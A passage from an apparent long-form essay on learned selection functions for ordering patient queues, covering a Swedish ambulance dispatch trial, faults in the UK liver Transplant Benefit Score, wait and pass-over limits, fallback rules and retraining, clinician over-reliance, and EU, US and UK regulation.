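| Patients | 1,285 | 1,479 |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
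| Dispatcher chose the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch, chosen patient | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median time to dispatch, chosen patient | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Median time to dispatch, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high when dispatchers saw the score (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The score led to one more correct choice in every 17 situations. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, because most situations involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. The score raised the dispatchers' margin over chance from 7 percentage points to nearly 13.

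The result is fragile. The team had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis. The analysis filled in missing vital signs with a partly random procedure, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random seed can change whether the result is significant. A second measure, based on what the ambulance crew found and did and on later admission or death, gave a similar odds ratio of 1.31, which is some support for a real effect.

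The arms were also unequal in size, with 969 situations against 876 before exclusions. When the software hid the score, dispatchers may have repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing it. The software put exact repeats in the same arm, but dispatchers could get round this by adding a patient to the comparison. Patients in the two arms were similar in age and sex, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the results.

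Spangler and colleagues think the effect would have been larger if dispatchers had followed the score more often. They estimate that always following it would have raised correct choices to 72.2 percent. They also estimate that in the fifth of situations where dispatchers overrode the score, the dispatchers' choice was correct about 20 percentage points less often than the score's would have been. An earlier trial of software that alerts dispatchers to cardiac arrests found no effect, and its team also blamed this on staff not acting on the alerts.

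This explanation depends on NEWS being the right standard. A dispatcher might send the ambulance to someone in severe pain whose pulse and breathing are normal, and that would count as an error in the trial. The colour signal made no clear difference to how often dispatchers followed the score (81.7 percent for red and 80.3 percent for orange), even though the score was much more reliable when the signal was red. If dispatchers had followed the score only when the signal was red and used their own judgement otherwise, 71.8 percent of choices would have been correct, almost as many as if they had always followed it.

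The trial does not show whether such a score would leave any patient waiting indefinitely. A service that used the score alone, without a rule for waiting time, could keep passing over the same low-risk patient. Dispatchers left out situations in which the calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart, and those are the situations in which a long wait has to be weighed against a higher risk. The median times also don't measure the longest waits.

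### Whether the ambulance patients changed

The score comes from Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*. They trained models on ambulance records from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on patients from 2018. One model used only information available to the dispatch centre. Its AUC was 0.73 for hospital admission, 0.70 for critical care and 0.79 for death within two days. The AUCs for the nurses' priority levels were 0.51, 0.57 and 0.66, so for admission they were hardly better than guessing.

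The team then asked what would happen if the score replaced the nurses' levels, with the same number of patients at each level. The table shows which patients would have received the lowest priority.

| Patients at the lowest priority who | Nurses' levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| were admitted to hospital | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| needed critical care | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| needed treatment from the ambulance crew | 60.5% | 75.0% |
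| went to hospital with lights and sirens | 1.7% | 6.1% |

The score had passed its validation and was far better by the hospital's measures, but it would have been a poor way to prioritise ambulance calls because it would have given the lowest priority to more people who needed a crew quickly. A severe allergic reaction is a typical case, since it needs urgent treatment on the spot but often little hospital care afterwards.

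The trial therefore used a different score. The new version also used the free text that dispatchers typed, and it predicted four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. It weighted them 4:2:1:1. Its training data started in 2019. Because the two scores differ, the original score's good results on 2018 patients are not direct evidence that the new one works, and the trial does not show how well the original would have performed on later patients.

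There is little sign that the patients had become much sicker. The average NEWS among patients at the two lower priority levels was about 2.7 in 2018 and about 2.9 in the trial. The comparison is rough because the 2018 figure covers patients whom an ambulance took to an emergency department, while the trial covers adults waiting during a shortage.

Spangler and colleagues froze the model at the start, and a monitoring committee checked for drift by tracking how closely the scores matched the patients' later NEWS. The team retrained the model in December 2021, after the committee saw a possible decline early in the trial, and again in June 2024, when the second region joined. The paper describes the tool as stable over nearly four years, but that result is for a model the team retrained twice.

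The model ran unchanged for 30 months between the two updates. Across the trial, the match between scores and NEWS showed no downward trend in the months after an update. This comes closer to testing a frozen function in live use than anything in the simulation studies, but it does not test acuity shift, because the analysis tracked the match over time and did not compare periods with different patient mixes. If the mix stayed much the same for those 30 months, we would expect the match to hold steady.

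For two of 41 types of call, fever and difficulty breathing, the type of call still helped to predict NEWS after the team had adjusted for the risk score. The score was therefore somewhat inaccurate for these patients. A bad winter for respiratory infections would bring many more of them, which suggests that such a shift could do harm.

### Triage software and X-ray queues

Evidence from emergency departments is weaker. The before-and-after study by Levin and colleagues had no control group. The triage software also moved many patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, so any comparison of waits within a triage level is misleading.

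Suppose 49 of every 100 patients are at level 3, where 39 wait 50 minutes and 10 with milder conditions wait 70. Another 24 patients, at levels 4 and 5, wait 90 minutes. If the software moves the 10 milder patients down to level 4 or 5 and nobody's wait changes, the average wait falls from 54 to 50 minutes at level 3 and from 90 to 84 minutes at levels 4 and 5. Both groups appear to do better, although no patient sees a doctor any sooner. A hospital can avoid this error by grouping patients by something the software does not alter, such as their vital signs on arrival, or by having nurses use the old scale to grade a sample of patients from before and after the change.

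For imaging, the randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues found no significant effect on the lung cancer diagnostic pathway. This doesn't contradict the simulations in which urgent scans waited less, because reading the X-ray is only one step in the pathway. If a scan waits two days to be read in a 40-day pathway, even a perfect order can save at most two days. An audit of an imaging queue therefore needs to measure both the wait for the reading and the time to diagnosis.

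### How the liver score works

Before 2018, the UK offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. It offers most livers from donors who died of brain injury to named adults anywhere in the country, ranked by a Transplant Benefit Score. Centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

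The score combines seven facts about the donor with 21 about the patient, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. Each comes from a survival model of a standard kind, the Cox regression, in which a patient's chance of being alive at time t is

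S(t) = S₀(t)^m, where m = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here S₀ is the survival curve of a baseline patient, each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or a blood test result, and each β is the weight for that fact. If 90 percent of baseline patients survive a year, a patient with m = 2 has an 81 percent chance of surviving the year and a patient with m = 5 has a 59 percent chance. Adding up a patient's daily chances of being alive over five years gives the expected days alive in that period.

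The computer estimates the weights from past patients, so this is a learned selection function, but anyone who has the weights and the baseline curves can work out a score with a spreadsheet. The owners can also edit it more precisely than anyone could edit a forest of 200 trees. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, they set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in May 2023 in the models for patients without cancer.

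Waiting time plays no part in the score because, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, it does not help to predict need or benefit. A patient whose test results hold steady therefore gains no priority by waiting, and sicker patients who join later can keep going ahead indefinitely, which meets the definition of starvation. Waiting time affects the order only for a group of patients with less common reasons for a transplant, such as unbearable itching. The scheme sends a randomly chosen 10 percent of the livers to this group.

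### Cancer that seemed to lengthen life

In the scheme's first three years, patients with liver cancer as well as chronic liver disease rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to die or become too ill for a transplant while on the list (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

To find out why, Attia and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, calculated their scores, and then recalculated them with cancer added. Adding cancer lowered the patients' chance of an offer. The model for survival without a transplant predicted that a small tumour would roughly double a patient's survival and that a large one would increase it by about half. If a patient's expected survival on the list rises from 300 to 600 days, and survival with a transplant stays at 1,600 days, the score falls from 1,300 to 1,000.

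Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the fault to separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model was fitted to its own group, and the cancer patients may have been healthier in other ways. The weights within each model can all look sensible. The absurd result appears only when someone scores the same patient with both models, so a simple simulation was enough to find a fault that could be missed by reading the weights.

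One model predicted fewer complications from pneumonia in patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Waiting-list records can mislead in the same way. If doctors give a transplant to anyone whose cancer starts to grow, the records of people still waiting contain mostly slow-growing tumours.

A low score can still be right for many cancer patients. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) finds that patients with liver cancer more often have better liver function, and that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. A commenter on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a similar reply in *The Lancet*, that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and that the cancer can return after an early transplant. But the 2023 study also finds that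 patients with cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it, the opposite of what the British score predicted. These arguments can explain why cancer patients as a group rank lower, but not why a patient should rank lower with cancer than without it if nothing else about them changes.

### Why younger patients scored low

The five-year limit causes a different problem, because it can favour the patient who would gain fewer years of life. Suppose a 60-year-old would live 9 months without a transplant and 15 years with one, and a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without and 35 years with one. The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years. Within five years, however, the older patient can gain up to 4.25 years and the younger one only up to 2.5, so the older patient gets the liver.

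Among patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, liver disease was equally severe in both age groups, with a median score of 56 on UKELD, the UK's standard severity scale.

| Median predicted by the score's models | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

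Survival with a transplant hardly differs between the groups, because most patients in both live close to the full five years. The score therefore depends almost entirely on survival without a transplant, although Narayanan and colleagues note that predicting survival after a transplant was meant to be its main advantage over the old system. It is uncertain whether older patients with equally severe disease die three times as fast, because the waiting-list records have short follow-up and are biased.

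A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. That claim is stronger than the Edinburgh figures support. They suggest that many younger patients could score high enough, but only with a UKELD score above 60, while some older patients could do so with a UKELD score below 49, the minimum for joining the list. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, quotes the same comparison. It also includes an account from a patient who waited more than three years, became too ill to work and had a transplant at 39.

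This was foreseeable without the records. A patient group had objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. The 31-year-old woman whose case the newspaper described discovered the age effect by entering different values into a web calculator that researchers had built.

### Whether the scheme saved lives

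The scheme's owners tested the score before using it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the survival models from registry data and simulated allocation for a separate set of patients. They compared three policies (ranking by need alone, by survival after transplant alone, and by the difference between them) with what had happened, and chose the third after counting deaths on the list and years of life. But totals like these can improve while one group does worse. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the simulations already showed clear signs that survival after transplant contributed little to the score.

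Defenders of the liver-allocation scheme answer critics by pointing out that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, compared with the period before it. Survival from the time of joining the list improved, and survival after transplants did not get worse. The scheme also moved livers from younger to older patients, which evened out death rates across ages. Anyone who puts need first could consider that fairer.

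This before-and-after comparison covers two changes made in March 2018. The score replaced the old ranking, and national offering replaced regional offering. Some of the lives may have been saved because livers reached very sick patients in regions that previously had too few. A national list ranked by a simple severity score might have saved those patients too, but nobody ran that comparison in practice.

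The later figures do not show a lasting fall in the share of adults who died or became too ill within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that this share was 10 to 11 percent for those who joined in the three years before the comparison date, and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since. At least one group of patients under the scheme therefore did slightly worse than any from those three years, though the pandemic may explain this.

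Acuity shift did not cause the score's faults. Chronic liver disease made up 71 percent of adults joining the non-emergency list in the year before the scheme, 77 percent in 2020/21 and 71 percent again in 2024/25. Liver cancer's share fell from 20 to 18 to 17 percent over the same years. The stability index for the change up to 2020/21 is only about 0.03, so a chart of the patient mix would not have raised an alarm while the score was passing over cancer patients. The owners also suspended named offers from 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, and let each centre give the liver to any of its urgent patients. The scheme was therefore never tested under the hardest conditions.

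Another failure came from an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, not from the model or the patients. The update, made on 11 September 2019, introduced an untested change that altered how many patients appeared by name on the liver list. The owners removed the change eight days later.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* describes the routine monitoring, which uses monthly charts of deaths within 90 days of a transplant at each centre. These charts can reveal a problem with surgery, but they leave out patients who never received a liver.

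The livers that centres allocate themselves may also have hidden some of the harm. The charity PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease that often starts before middle age. In *NLOS*, its response to a 2025 draft review of the scheme, the charity says that the score disadvantages these patients and that the centre-allocated livers have given doctors some scope to help them. Figures for the whole waiting list include patients helped this way, so they can make the score look fairer than it is.

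### What has changed since

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the weights and baseline curves on 4 October 2022 but kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues describe this revision as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked. The owners' summary from October 2025 gives deaths and removals only for all adult patients together, so it cannot show whether the revision corrected the bias.

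A full review of the scheme followed in 2025. Its draft proposed a score based on need, with measures beyond UKELD that could include quality of life, and recommended that the calculation no longer use age unadjusted. It also proposed an appeals process and a calculator to show patients their own priority. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but called it "deeply concerning" that changes agreed earlier had been delayed for more than five years.

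A score based on need would not predict benefit after a transplant, so the five-year limit on that benefit would no longer apply. It could still have an error like the one about cancer, because that error came from the part that measures need, the model of survival without a transplant.

The review was complete by December 2025, as Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin*. He named two people to lead the introduction of the new scheme, including Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter that had exposed the cancer error.

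## Wait limits, fallback rules and the duty to act

The UK's liver scheme ran for four and a half years before its weights were revised in October 2022, and during that time doctors could not override a rank they thought was wrong. A hospital can reduce its exposure to faults like this by adding simple rules that apply regardless of the learned function's output.

### Limits on waiting and on being passed over

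A wait limit is a check that runs before each of the function's choices takes effect. If any patients have waited longer than the maximum for their category, the one who has waited longest goes next. This puts overdue patients ahead of everyone else but doesn't guarantee when they will be seen. In a department with one doctor and consultations of up to 20 minutes, a patient who reaches the limit with two other overdue patients ahead may wait another hour. To keep waits under six hours, the limit might therefore have to be set at five.

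Each forced choice makes every urgent patient in the queue wait one consultation longer. A 15-minute consultation uses up the whole target time for category 2. The hospital could let category 2 patients go ahead of overdue ones, but then the limit would protect nobody while the category 2 queue stayed full. The queue is unlikely to stay full when category 2 makes up 6.5 percent of arrivals. Exempting category 3 as well would be much riskier, because category 3 could make up half of arrivals after a shift in the urgency mix.

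The hospital can also require a nurse to reassess each patient at a set time. This takes a nurse's time rather than a doctor's, so the hospital may be able to meet the requirement even when doctors are overloaded. Reassessment gives staff another chance to identify patients whose urgency was underrated at triage, but it does not shorten the wait if the nurse confirms the original category.

A pass-over limit caps the number of later arrivals who can go ahead of a patient. With a limit of 10, a patient who finds eight people waiting will have at most 18 go first, provided that anyone who comes back from tests counts as a new arrival. The check is easy to program because the person who has waited longest always has the highest count, since anyone who overtakes a patient also overtakes everybody still waiting who joined the queue earlier. When that count reaches 10, that person goes next, which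 overtakes nobody. The limit therefore holds however many patients arrive, although the time it takes to see those 18 people can still grow.

A limit on how many patients can overtake another works less well when a larger share of patients are urgent. In the earlier fixed-priority example, the shift raised the average number of urgent patients who overtook each less urgent patient from 3.9 to 13.5. A limit of 10 would apply occasionally before that shift and routinely after it, each time making urgent patients wait for someone less urgent.

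A monotonic constraint requires that a longer wait never lowers a patient's priority. Several common tree-fitting programs can enforce it by rejecting any split that would give a longer wait a lower score. This prevents a learned function from choosing another queue because a category 5 patient has waited a long time, and it does little harm to urgent patients. But the constraint has to cover every input that rises as the patient waits. In Furian and colleagues' forest, the average and median waits of a queue rise along with its longest wait, so if only the longest were constrained, a longer wait could still lower priority through the other two.

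The constraint does not prevent starvation. A score that stops rising after five hours satisfies it, and so does the accumulating priority rule whose weight of 0.006 left category 5 patients waiting nearly six hours on average. The constraint is best used with one of the two limits.

### When more patients arrive than doctors can see

Suppose a doctor sees four patients an hour, while one urgent and four less urgent patients arrive every hour, evenly spaced. After t hours, 5t patients have arrived and the doctor has seen 4t. A two-hour wait limit holds only if the doctor has already seen everyone who arrived more than two hours ago:

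5 × (t − 2) ≤ 4 × t

This is false once t passes 10 hours, and no selection function can make it true. If urgent patients go first, the others start waiting longer than the limit after only eight hours.

The table shows how long patients have waited when the doctor calls them. In the last two columns, anyone who has waited two hours goes ahead of everyone who hasn't, and overdue patients go in order of arrival.

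| Hours since the rush began | Urgent, no limit | Less urgent, no limit | Urgent, two-hour limit | Less urgent, two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | under 15 min | 2 h | under 15 min | 2 h |
| 10 | under 15 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h | 2 h |
| 12 | under 15 min | 3 h | 2 h 24 min | 2 h 24 min |
| 16 | under 15 min | 4 h | 3 h 12 min | 3 h 12 min |

From the eighth hour, four less urgent patients become overdue every hour, and treating them takes up all of the doctor's time. Urgent patients then wait until they are overdue too, and from the tenth hour the department sees everyone in order of arrival. By hour 16, the limit shortens each less urgent patient's wait by 48 minutes and lengthens each urgent patient's wait by about three hours. A shorter limit for urgent patients would not help, because once overdue, they would still be seen in order of arrival.

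Taking the most urgent overdue patient first would protect urgent patients, but it would bring back the long waits that the limit was meant to prevent. Only more capacity or fewer arrivals can stop the waits from growing. A rise in the number of overdue patients should therefore trigger an alert to someone who can call in another doctor or send minor cases elsewhere. The hospital also needs to decide in advance when that person may suspend the limit. I would suspend it before it delayed category 2 patients, and have nurses reassess everyone else at fixed intervals.

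### Switching to the simple rule

When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital can switch from the learned function to a simple fallback rule. This limits how long a fault can last to the time it takes to notice it, make the switch and clear the queue, but only if the monitor detects the fault.

The fallback rule starts with whatever queue the function has left. Suppose a category 5 patient has been waiting five hours. Under fixed priority, that patient goes behind every new patient in categories 2 to 4. Under accumulating priority with Furian and colleagues' original weights, the patient has a score of 300 × 0.187, or 56. A category 2 patient passes that score after 8 minutes and a category 3 patient after 23, both within their target times. A category 4 patient needs 107 minutes, well beyond the one-hour target. Accumulating priority therefore clears the backlog mostly by making category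 4 patients wait longer, which seems a reasonable way to share the delay.

The fallback can also be worse than the function it replaces. In Furian and colleagues' busiest scenario, category 5 patients who needed one consultation waited more than twice as long under accumulating priority as under the forest, even though both had been fitted to those conditions. A hospital that switched from the forest to accumulating priority because waits were growing would have made these patients wait much longer. The fallback rule therefore needs the same audit and wait limits as the function.

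### Retraining, retuning or switching off

Switching to the simple rule takes minutes. Retuning its weights requires simulating the new mix and perhaps a night of computing. Retraining the function takes longer because the result needs more thorough checking, and a hospital that relies on its own records must first collect data on enough patients from the new mix.

Retraining may not be worth the delay. The retrained forest beat retuned accumulating priority on only two of the three alternative mixes that Furian and colleagues tried. A change in the mix may also end before a retrained function is ready, as the first wave of Covid-19 might have. It makes sense to switch to the simple rule at once, retune it within days, and retrain only if the new mix persists.

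A retrained function needs a new audit. Its code and list of inputs may be the same, but the thresholds in its trees are different, so earlier simulation results and proofs no longer apply. Refitting can introduce a serious fault even in a simple rule. The 0.006 weight came from the same search method and objective as the earlier 0.187, with only the number of arrivals changed.

Wait limits and pass-over limits make the new audit easier because they hold for any selection function. The auditor still has to check how often each function triggers them. If the old function triggered the wait limit for 1 patient in 200 and the new one triggers it for 1 in 10, the limit is masking a fault in the new function, and urgent patients are waiting longer as a result.

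Safe policy improvement methods aim to replace a baseline policy with little risk of doing worse. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, hold back part of the records for a final test. They replace the old policy only if the test shows with high confidence that the new policy's performance exceeds a chosen minimum. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the new policy depart from the baseline only where the records contain enough examples of the alternative choice, and have it copy the baseline everywhere else.

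The second idea suits a queue whose mix may shift, because a function built this way would follow the simple rule in any waiting room unlike those in its data. But if a department has always followed accumulating priority exactly, its records show no other choices, and the function could never depart from the rule. A simulator can supply the missing examples, though they are open to the usual doubts about simulators. The guarantees also assume that the service still works as it did when the data were collected, and they cover only the total score, which can improve even while category 5 patients wait indefinitely.

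### Whether staff catch errors

Clinicians can protect patients in ways that no wait limit can, because they notice things the computer has no record of, such as a patient turning grey. They are much less certain to catch the function's mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing explanations along with the biased advice recovered only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Diagnosing written cases differs from working in a waiting room, but the biased advice lowered average accuracy even without a queue of patients to distract the clinicians.

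In the Swedish dispatch trial, which studied real decisions, dispatchers who overrode the score were right less often than the score would have been, at least by the trial's imperfect measure. The trial gives no sign that they could tell when the score was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two errors that come from relying too much on software: following bad advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA warns, in guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), that this over-reliance grows when staff have to act quickly. Starvation makes the second error more likely. Each choice of a category 4 patient over a category 5 patient looks sensible, and a nurse who comes on shift at 8 p.m. hasn't seen the previous 14 such choices. The screen should therefore show how long each patient has waited and how often others have gone ahead.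 Staff should be able to override a choice without permission, and the hospital should record the reason, since a cluster of overrides may be the first sign of a fault.

### Who must act in the European Union

Whatever the law requires, someone on every shift needs the authority to switch the function off without calling the vendor. Someone else, who is not busy with patients, has to investigate the alarm and decide when to switch the function back on.

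The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that prioritises patients in emergency departments as covered, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Software that is legally a medical device can instead be high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products. Having a nurse confirm each choice does not by itself remove the high-risk status. A risk model and the rule that turns its predictions into a queue count as one system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals.

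Surgical waiting lists are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page places appointment scheduling outside the emergency category. Under a separate heading, on access to public services, it lists software that prioritises home-care hours as high-risk. A score used to decide who has an operation first seems closer to the home-care example, but the page does not settle whether such a score is high-risk.

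These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the original dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| On the Act's own list, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
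| Regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption could give a private hospital a reason not to retrain an old function after the mix of patient urgency shifts, because retraining might count as a significant change.

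According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, once the duties apply, a hospital must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, a minimum too short for an auditor to compare this winter's queue with last winter's.

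A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider planned the changes and documented them in the first assessment. For emergency triage software that is not a medical device, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The Act therefore does not guarantee an audit that an outsider can reproduce.

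### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the main question is whether queue-ordering software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians is not a device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation for themselves, which the FDA does not consider possible for critical, time-sensitive decisions. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses medical images, sepsis alarms, and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

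None of its examples is a program that orders a waiting room. By the same reasoning, software that predicts emergency patients' risks and tells staff whom to see next is probably a device, and so is a program that reads X-rays to reorder a radiology queue. A rule that uses only the triage category and waiting time is harder to classify. US law separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health-care facility, such as appointment scheduling, and a vendor could argue that this exclusion covers such a rule.

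For medical devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way to approve retraining in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. A plan for a selection function could include wait limits that every retrained version must meet in simulation, so the approval would require a new audit each time the function is retrained.

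Monitoring after release is weaker. US hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, but staff may never connect a death in a crowded waiting room with the software that set the order of the queue.

The UK is still changing its rules. Software there is also a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a risk model for triage is more likely to qualify than a program that sorts by category and waiting time. In 2025 the government strengthened the requirements for monitoring devices after sale, and its *Implementation of the future regulations* schedules new pre-sale requirements for 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* reports that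 the draft includes a route for planned software changes similar to the American one.

More changes may follow. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare sent its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) to the MHRA in September 2026, and the government is due to respond separately.
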